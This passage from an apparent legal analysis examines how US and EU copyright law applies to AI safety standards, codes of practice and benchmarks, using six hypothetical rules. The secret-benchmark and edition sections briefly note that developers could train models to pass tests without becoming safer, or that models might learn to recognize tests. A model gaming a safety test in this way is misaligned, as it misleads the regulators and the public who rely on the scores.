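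JTC 21 relies heavily on international texts. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN avoid writing separate standards on the same subject. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how this works for the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical approach to logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 relates that approach to the Act, and an annex matches its clauses to the legal requirements. In June 2026, the international text was a final draft and the European one was open for comment.

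A company that wants the presumption may therefore need two documents, one of which belongs to ISO and the IEC. This resembles the Philadelphia example, where the building code adopted a second private text. The AI Act could make more ISO and IEC texts necessary for European compliance, which helps to explain why the two organizations are suing the Commission over its decision to release some of their standards.

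ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies this presumption. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM advertise certification to it, which shows that an outside auditor has examined how they manage AI risks. But the new European standard covers specific legal duties that ISO/IEC 42001 does not, and CEPA expects many companies to adopt both. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

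### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, not JTC 21's high-risk standards. For general-purpose models, companies can use a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess severe risks and write a framework for managing them.

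Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they have met their duties. Developers that don't must show another adequate way of complying. Relying on the code is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, because a developer can use the code as evidence but still bears the burden of proof.

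The code is the closest thing in current law to a shared safety standard for frontier AI. The Commission paid for the public process that produced it and published it online for free, so nobody depends on selling copies to cover the cost of writing it.

### Who owns the documents?

Most of the documents that matter for frontier AI today are free to read. The main exceptions are ISO's standards and the European standards for high-risk systems.

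NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile are works of the US government, so section 105 of the Copyright Act denies them copyright in the United States. A company may therefore copy them into its software, and an auditor may quote them at any length. But section 105 does not prevent the government from claiming copyright abroad, and it does not remove other people's copyright in passages that an agency has borrowed. NIST's framework, for example, quotes a few short definitions from ISO standards.

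The price and licence terms of ISO/IEC 42001 have so far not been a serious obstacle under American AI laws, because a company in Texas can use NIST's free profile instead and the frontier laws do not require any particular standard.

| Document | Role in current law | Who controls it | Access and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and Generative AI Profile | Texas names the profile in its defence | NIST, without US copyright | Free to read and copy in the United States |
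| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably a "recognized" framework in Texas | ISO and the IEC | 225 Swiss francs, with a licence that restricts sharing |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them | CEN, CENELEC and their national members | National bodies sell them, and EU law gives a right to request access |
| EU code of practice | Developers may rely on it to show compliance | Published by the Commission | Free to read online |
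| A developer's own framework | The developer must follow it in California, and under the New York and Illinois laws once their duties start | The developer | Free to read online, with some redactions |

This table does not list all private guidance on frontier AI. The "industry-consensus best practices" in the three state laws could include technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum publishes its reports online for free, but that does not by itself give others permission to republish them. The same is true of the frameworks that developers must post on their websites.

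Free access to Europe's main compliance guide for frontier models may also be temporary. The AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice, which anyone can download, only "until a harmonised standard is published". If CEN and CENELEC write one for general-purpose models, it would replace the code as the main guide, and national standards bodies would sell it.

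## Applying the tests to frontier-AI safety standards

No US court appears to have ruled on whether an AI safety standard keeps its copyright after a law adopts it. The answers below are therefore predictions about six hypothetical rules, based on decisions about building codes, billing codes and steel pipes.

Four kinds of user might want to copy the text behind each rule. An auditor might quote clauses in a report, a deployer might put the whole text on its internal network, a website operator might post it for anyone to read, and a software company might build it into a compliance product. All four may read a lawful copy, cite its clause numbers and explain its requirements in their own words. The predictions apply to users who have not accepted licence terms that restrict them further.

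The location of the lawsuit, not the state that made the rule, determines which circuit's precedents apply. The Fifth Circuit applied *Veeck* to Canadian codes, so it would presumably apply the decision to a code enacted in California. But the operator of a national website might have to defend itself in a less favourable court unless it sues first, as Peter Veeck did.

### A compulsory standard written for enactment

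Suppose a standards body writes a safety code for frontier AI and urges states to enact it. One state adopts the 2027 edition by name and fines companies that deploy a model in breach of it.

This is the closest of the six rules to *Veeck*, in which the Fifth Circuit held that "as law, the model codes enter the public domain". All four copiers could use the enacted text there, provided they presented it as the state's law and copied only what the state enacted. If the state left out an annex on biological tests, the standards body would keep its copyright in the annex. The software company could turn the enacted text into an interactive questionnaire, since nobody has an exclusive right to adapt a text in the public domain.

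The Department of Justice suggested that rules for a highly specialized industry might be different, and the standards body might argue that frontier AI is such an industry because few companies build or deploy frontier models. A court that agreed would have to explain why companies in a specialized industry have less right to copy the rules they must follow, which the Department did not do.

The Ninth Circuit might decide differently. In *Practice Management*, it upheld the AMA's copyright partly because users could easily buy the billing codes, and they could just as easily buy a model safety code sold at a modest price. But a judge there could distinguish that decision because the AMA did not write its codes to be enacted into law. In New York, the considerations a trial court applied to building codes in 2020 would mostly favour the copiers, though that court's decision does not bind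 other judges.

Where the copyright survives, each copier needs a fair use defence. An auditor who quotes a few clauses to explain a finding should have a good one in any circuit. The website could rely on the Third and D.C. Circuits' decisions if it posted only the enacted edition and arranged it by jurisdiction, but it would still need evidence about sales. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the 2001 panel decision, *Veeck v. S. Bldg. Code Congress Int'l*, records the panel's view that widespread posting like Veeck's could severely undermine the market for the codes. The full court later avoided that question by treating the codes as law, but a website outside the Fifth Circuit cannot rely on that result.

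The deployer has a weaker fair use defence. Restrepo cited *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* on the relevance of a company's for-profit status. In that 1994 decision, the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose researchers had photocopied journal articles for their files. The deployer could answer that, unlike Texaco's researchers, its staff have to obey the text they copy. This difference is important, but the deployer would still be using the text much as a paying customer does.

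The result for the software company may depend on what it charges for. UpCodes gives away the text and sells extra tools, including AI tools. A product that showed the text only to subscribers would look more like profiting from the text "without paying the customary price", a test of commercial use that Restrepo took from an earlier Supreme Court decision. Mass Law Blog, which criticized the D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision, had warned that the court's reasoning might extend beyond non-profits, and it regards the UpCodes case as proof. Excusing a company that charges for the text itself would take that reasoning further.

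### A compulsory ISO standard

The state might instead require compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, distinguish technical standards, such as test procedures, from management standards, which cover an organization's structures and processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that many kinds of organization can use even if no law requires it.

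It is therefore an extrinsic standard, and *Veeck*'s holding does not cover it. The reasons behind *Veeck* may still apply, since a deployer facing a fine needs the exact wording. A court in Texas could rule either way. Brodoff (2005), a lawyer who had represented NFPA, told standards bodies in the talk *From A to Veeck* that the exception for extrinsic standards was one of the ambiguities that made litigation "perilous for potential copiers". The Fifth Circuit's decision on the Canadian codes did not remove that risk, because those were model codes.

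ISO would be in a strong position in the Ninth Circuit because anyone may buy the 51-page standard for 225 Swiss francs. A deployer that needed copies for fifty employees would pay 11,250 francs at the single-user price. That is a nuisance for a small business, but hardly the denial of access that worried Browning.

Fair use gives the website a better chance. UpCodes was likely to succeed in defending its copy of ASTM A252, even though that standard was also written for industry. But nine of the ten standards in that case were out of date. If a rule names the current edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the website would be copying the edition ISO is selling. Each free copy could replace a sale, and the website could not argue that buyers had moved on to a newer edition.

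The wording of the rule also matters. Restrepo wrote that "the scope of the reference controls the extent of incorporation". If the state required only a risk assessment that met the standard, the website could justify posting the clauses on risk assessment and whatever helps explain them, but it would have little reason to post those on staff training.

The software company would probably need a licence. ISO already licenses its text for use in compliance software, so unlicensed copying would reduce its existing licensing income. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees of this kind as market harm. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* also weighs against the company, although that case concerned editorial summaries with no legal force.

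The company would have a better argument if its product stored the standard only to compare it with a customer's policies and never displayed the text. *A.V. v. iParadigms*, which Restrepo cited, allowed a plagiarism checker to store whole student essays for comparison. But ISO licenses its standards to software companies, whereas the students had no business licensing essays to plagiarism checkers.

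The auditor and the deployer are in much the same position as they would be with a model code outside the Fifth Circuit. The auditor may quote as much of the standard as necessary for the report, and the deployer will probably have to buy licences.

### A safe harbour for following the standard

Suppose instead that a law gives companies a defence to certain lawsuits if they follow ISO/IEC 42001, and lets other companies show in another way that they were careful. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would create similar protection against product liability claims.

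This statute does not require anyone to follow the standard, so the copyright would probably survive in every circuit. The Department of Justice supported the result in *Veeck* but insisted that a government can use a standard without changing its copyright status if it does not enact the text as a general law. The Red Book decision also supports this conclusion, because the insurers in that case could use other approved methods to value a car.

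Even when a standard is voluntary for the company, someone injured by its AI system could lose her claim because the company followed that standard, though she had no say in the choice. To contest the defence, she needs to know what the standard requires. Her lawyer could buy a copy and file the relevant clauses with the court, which should be fair use.

Her position also helps the public website. The D.C. Circuit allowed full copying of standards that an agency had given "legal effect", and a rule that defeats an injured person's claim has a legal effect. But an American court could reply that a company can learn all its duties without reading the standard. The website's defence would be arguable in the Third and D.C. Circuits, but weaker than for a compulsory standard.

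The deployer and the software company would have more trouble. A deployer that chooses the safe harbour gets a valuable benefit in return for buying the standard, so a court is unlikely to excuse it from paying for extra copies. The software company would be selling help with an optional benefit and would still need ISO's licence.

This could change if companies had to use the safe harbour in practice, for example because no insurer would cover them otherwise. The European Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law even though manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways. An American court that considered the statute's practical effect might be more willing to treat the standard as law, but *Practice Management* and the Red Book decision would give it reasons not to.

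### Incident codes under an exclusive licence

A regulator requires companies to report AI incidents using a private organization's set of codes. The organization gives the regulator a free licence, and in return the regulator promises to use no other codes.

In the Ninth Circuit this promise would probably be copyright misuse, and all four copiers could use that defence while the promise lasted. Browning took the rule from the Fourth Circuit and also cited a 1996 Fifth Circuit decision that recognized it, so the copiers might succeed in those circuits too. The question may still be open in the Seventh Circuit, where PatientRightsAdvocate.org has sued the AMA.

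Building a business on this defence would be risky. The organization could release the regulator from the promise, as the AMA did, and then argue that its right to sue had returned. If that argument succeeded, a software company with the codes built into its product would have to buy a licence or remove them, and the website might have to take them down.

If the regulator made no promise and simply decided to require one scheme, there would be no misuse, and the copiers would need another argument.

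*Veeck* might permit copying if the organization wrote the codes for regulators and campaigned for their adoption. But incident codes look more like the AMA's billing codes than a building code, because they tell a company how to describe a failure, not how to prevent one. Jones also distinguished the government's official coding system from the AMA's book, so a copier in the Fifth Circuit would do better to copy the regulator's published list than the organization's manual.

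A deployer that enters a few codes on an incident report, or an auditor who mentions them, hardly needs any of these arguments, because the codes exist for such uses and the amount copied is tiny. The website and the software company need the complete, current list, which is also what the organization sells. Without the misuse defence, their fair use case would resemble the difficult one that PatientRightsAdvocate.org is trying to make about the AMA's codes.

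### Audit criteria that belong to an auditor

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to undergo a yearly audit against criteria that one audit firm wrote for its own clients. The firm refuses to sell the criteria to its competitors.

How *Veeck* applies depends on what the law requires of the developer. If the developer has to satisfy the criteria, they set out its legal duties, and Jones's reasons for free copying are strong even though the firm did not write a model code. If the developer only has to undergo the audit and publish the result, the criteria mainly guide the auditor and would be closer to an extrinsic standard.

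Official approval alone would not put the criteria in the public domain. Brodoff notes that in *Danielson v. Winchester-Conant Properties* (2003), the First Circuit rejected an argument based on *Veeck* about architectural drawings. The drawings were part of a restrictive covenant, a set of limits on the use of land, that a town government had approved. By analogy, a regulator could approve one auditor's test plan for one developer without putting the plan in the public domain. Requiring the whole industry to follow the same plan would be much more like passing a law.

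*Practice Management* would help the copiers more here than with any of the other compulsory texts. Browning relied on the lack of evidence that anyone had trouble getting the AMA's codes, and a firm that refuses competitors access to its criteria would supply that evidence. A court might then consider the remedies he listed, including a due process defence and a compulsory licence at a reasonable royalty, but it would have no example of their use in such a case. The firm could weaken the complaint about access by selling the criteria, even at a high price.

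Rival auditors can also argue that copyright in a description of an audit method does not cover the method itself. The Supreme Court established this in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), which concerned a book explaining a system of bookkeeping. A competitor with a lawful copy could carry out the audit and write up the results in its own words, quoting a criterion where the exact wording mattered. The software company could automate the checks without reproducing the text.

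A developer or deployer that had to satisfy the criteria would have its strongest case for copying them internally if the firm refused to sell it a copy. If copies were on sale, its position would be much the same as with the ISO standard. The public website's case for posting the criteria would be strongest if they bound the whole industry and weakest if they were an audit firm's working papers that nobody else had to follow.

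### A benchmark with secret questions

Finally, a rule prohibits deploying any model that scores below 95% on a privately owned benchmark, which tests whether the model refuses to help with biological weapons. The benchmark's owner keeps the questions secret because developers could otherwise train a model to pass without making it any safer.

*Veeck* would not help anyone get the questions, because it allows people to copy the law but does not make a private owner hand over a text. Copyright would matter only if somebody leaked the questions or saved them during a test.

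Even then, the questions are probably not the law. A state may require drivers to pass a written test, but the law they have to obey is the traffic code. If the state has published nothing else about what a safe model must do, however, the questions are the only full statement of the requirement, and a developer fined for failing could complain that it had no way to know the rule. Publishing the topics, the scoring method, the pass mark and some sample questions would largely answer that complaint. This is especially important for a federal agency, which could hardly call secret questions "reasonably available" to the companies affected.

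Browning's concern about access would also apply differently here, because a developer needs a fair opportunity to take the test rather than a copy to read. An owner that let only some developers run the benchmark would create a much more serious problem than one that kept the questions from everyone.

Publishing leaked questions would be hard to defend as fair use. In *Chicago Board of Education v. Substance* (2003), the Seventh Circuit ruled against a teacher who had published several of the city's secret school exams in order to criticize them. He could have quoted what his criticism needed, but he had not shown that he needed to publish so much. The case does not fully settle the matter, because those exams did not have the force of law. But a website that published leaked questions would lack UpCodes' main justification, because it could publish the rule and the pass mark without them.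 The owner would also lose nearly all of the questions' value, since developers could then train on them.

Each copier can still do something useful. An auditor can run the test under a confidentiality agreement and report the score, and a deployer can ask to see that score before it buys access to a model. The website can publish the scoring method and quote one or two faulty questions to show what is wrong with them. The software company can write its own practice questions from the public description.

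### The six rules compared

The table gives the likely results for someone who has not accepted any licence terms.

| Rule | Auditor quoting clauses | Deployer copying the text internally | Public website | Compliance software containing the text | Where the circuit matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory model code | Yes | Yes in the Fifth Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | Yes in the Fifth, probably in the Third and D.C. | Yes in the Fifth; elsewhere, safer if the text itself is free | The Ninth might uphold the copyright if copies are easy to buy |
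| Compulsory ISO standard | Yes, for short quotations | Probably needs licences | Good argument in the Third and D.C., but weaker than UpCodes' | Probably needs a licence | The Fifth could extend *Veeck* or treat the text as extrinsic |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for short quotations | Needs licences | Arguable | Needs a licence | Less than elsewhere, since the copyright probably survives everywhere |
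| Incident codes with a promise to use no others | Yes | Yes, while the promise lasts | Yes, while the promise lasts | Yes, but may need a licence later | The Fourth, Fifth and Ninth recognize misuse; the Seventh may not |
| An auditor's own criteria | Yes, for short quotations | Better case if the firm refuses to sell copies | Better case if the criteria bind the whole industry | May automate the method but probably not copy the text | *Veeck* may apply in the Fifth; refusal of access matters most in the Ninth |
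| Secret benchmark | May report the score | May ask for the score | May publish the rule and pass mark, but not the full set of questions | May sell its own practice questions | The Seventh has ruled against publishing secret exams |

Such results are hard to predict, as the UpCodes litigation shows. In his slides *New Legal Developments Impacting the Practice of Incorporation by Reference*, ASTM's lawyer Fee (2024) called the California and Pennsylvania trial court decisions "conflicting", although they differ largely because the courts ruled at different procedural stages.

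### What copyright does not settle

Copying a standard can breach a contract even when it doesn't infringe copyright. ISO's terms limit copying, sharing and use in software, and they bind the buyer even if a regulator later adopts the standard. *Veeck* gives little guidance on this because the court did not consider the licence on Veeck's disks, which the law firm Paul, Weiss found surprising. An auditor who plans to quote a standard should therefore check the terms before buying it.

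A copier who has not accepted any terms may face a different claim for getting the text from someone who has. Montgomery-Reeves notes that Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of wrongly interfering with a contract as well as infringing copyright, although the appeal concerned only copyright. A website that persuaded an ISO customer to pass on a file could expect a similar accusation.

ASTM also sued UpCodes for trademark infringement, a separate claim that Restrepo did not address because it was not part of the appeal. A website may generally use a standard's name to identify it, but it should not suggest that the standards body produced or approved the website. In the Fifth Circuit, this is another reason to label an enacted code as the state's law.

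Some standards bodies also own certification marks, which show that a product or company has passed a check against their requirements. A right to copy a standard's text does not include a right to use the mark. A software company could truthfully advertise a tool that helps customers prepare for an audit under the standard, but it could not put the certification mark on a customer's model just because the model passed the tool's checks.

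Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is more useful to a benchmark owner than copyright because it can cover the substance of a question as well as its wording. It does not stop someone from independently writing the same question, and it offers little help once the questions have spread online. A regulator that receives secret questions needs to decide in advance who can see them and what happens if someone files a public records request for them.

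None of these doctrines is designed to prevent dangerous disclosures. A safety standard might describe a laboratory procedure to explain which answers a model must refuse to give. Copyright would not stop anyone from explaining the procedure in different words, and the owner would be free to publish it. Fair use is also a poor tool for this problem. Restrepo considered whether copying might harm the public by leading ASTM to write fewer or worse standards, but not whether readers might misuse them.

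A state could make the danger worse by enacting a whole standard, including an annex with hazardous details. Under *Veeck*, anyone could copy the annex as law. Under the Third Circuit's approach, copying even non-mandatory appendices may be fair use when the law adopts the entire standard. The state should keep such details out of the adopted text and control access to them under a separate security rule.

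### Fixed editions and latest editions

AI standards are likely to go out of date quickly. Mueller and Yoo favour private standards partly because the people who write them are close to the technology and can respond to changes. They also acknowledge that detailed specifications give developers clearer guidance but are "more prone to obsolescence".

A law that names a fixed edition of a standard starts to fall out of date as soon as the standards body revises the standard. Suppose a state adopts the 2027 edition of a testing standard, and the body publishes new editions in 2028 and 2029. By 2029 most developers would want the newest tests but would still need the 2027 text to comply with the law. Restrepo thought that free copies of ASTM's outdated standards might be an "atypical scenario" in which the owner loses little, but with AI standards that scenario could become normal.

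A website's fair use defence gets stronger as the compulsory text gets older, so the public has the best claim to free copies when the rule is least useful for safety. Developers may also have to run two sets of tests. If the 2029 edition drops a test that models have learned to recognize, a company that follows only that better edition could violate the law by skipping the test.

A law could avoid this by always requiring the newest edition. Outside the Fifth Circuit, though, that would weaken a website's fair use defence, because every free copy would compete with the owner's current product.

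Automatic updating also lets a private organization change people's legal duties without a vote or an official decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed some coal producers and miners to set wages and hours for others in the industry. Laws that adopt a technical standard are less extreme, but a standards body dominated by AI developers could relax a test that its own members were failing. Mueller and Yoo themselves list industry capture among the risks of private standards. A company outside the body could also be in violation on the day a stricter edition appeared.

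The owner would also risk its copyright if a court accepted PatientRightsAdvocate.org's argument that such power makes a private organization a lawmaker.

A regulator could instead approve each edition before it becomes compulsory. That keeps an official responsible for the rule and gives companies time to adjust, but it takes staff time and leaves the old edition in force until the new one is approved. If a new edition appears every January and approval takes six months, the law is out of date for half of each year. The law would always be at least one edition behind if editions appeared every six months and approval took nine.

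The gap matters less if the regulator approves only the parts that impose duties. It could put lasting requirements in the rule, such as testing before deployment and reporting failures, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that it updates more often. It could also let a company use a newer edition if the company explained why the newer tests were at least as strict. Both approaches rely more on the regulator's judgment, so the regulator would need staff who understand the tests.

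### What a regulator could do, and what it would cost

The regulator could write the text itself. Federal employees' work has no US copyright, so everyone could copy a federal standard from the beginning. A state agency should expressly give up any copyright in its text, because section 105 of the Copyright Act covers only federal works and the Supreme Court's Georgia decision was about judges and legislators. The main difficulty would be hiring people who could design tests for the most capable models, and keeping enough of them to revise the tests. The agency could rely on outside experts instead, but Mueller and Yoo point out that those with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's.

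Using an existing public-domain text, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or its Generative AI Profile, would be cheaper. But these are general guides to managing risk and would fit less well, because they lack tests for whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The regulator would have to write those tests or let companies choose their own. It should also check that a free document is in the public domain. The Frontier Model Forum's reports, for example, may not be.

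A third possibility is to choose a private standard and buy the right to publish it. If ten developers and twenty audit firms each bought fifty copies of a standard at ISO's price for ISO/IEC 42001, its owner would earn 337,500 Swiss francs. A payment of about that size might satisfy a body that wrote a specialized standard mainly for those thirty organizations. ISO would probably want much more for ISO/IEC 42001 because a free copy on one state's website could reduce sales worldwide.

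The payment should cover posting the standard online and also let auditors quote it, deployers store and share it, and software companies build it into their products. The regulator also needs the right to keep old editions online. It should agree a price for future editions before the first becomes compulsory, because after that the owner would know that changing to another standard was expensive. The regulator should not accept a discount in return for a promise to use no other standard, because the Ninth Circuit held that the AMA misused its copyright by requiring such a promise when it licensed its medical procedure codes.

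Finally, a regulator could refuse to adopt any standard until its owner had published it for free. Under the Pro Codes Act, by contrast, the owner would have to post a standard once a government cited it. Here the owner could decline before its copyright was affected, so it would have little basis for a takings claim. The regulator should specify that people may copy the text, since a read-only website would not help the auditor or the software company much.

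The owner bears most of the cost of this option and may try to recover it through membership fees, which could give large AI developers more influence over the next edition. The owner could also sell commentary. According to the Department of Justice, the *Veeck* majority suggested that code writers could earn money this way. After the UpCodes decision, the owner would be wise to publish the commentary separately, because a court may let others copy explanatory notes that form part of an adopted standard. Some owners would refuse to publish for free, and the regulator might then have to settle for its second choice.

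None of this would work for secret benchmark questions, which lose their value once everyone can read them. A regulator could publish the test method and pass mark, keep the current questions in a secure government laboratory, and release old questions after replacing them, unless they contained hazardous details. It would have to keep paying for new questions and for enough supervision to satisfy developers that the secret test matched the public description.
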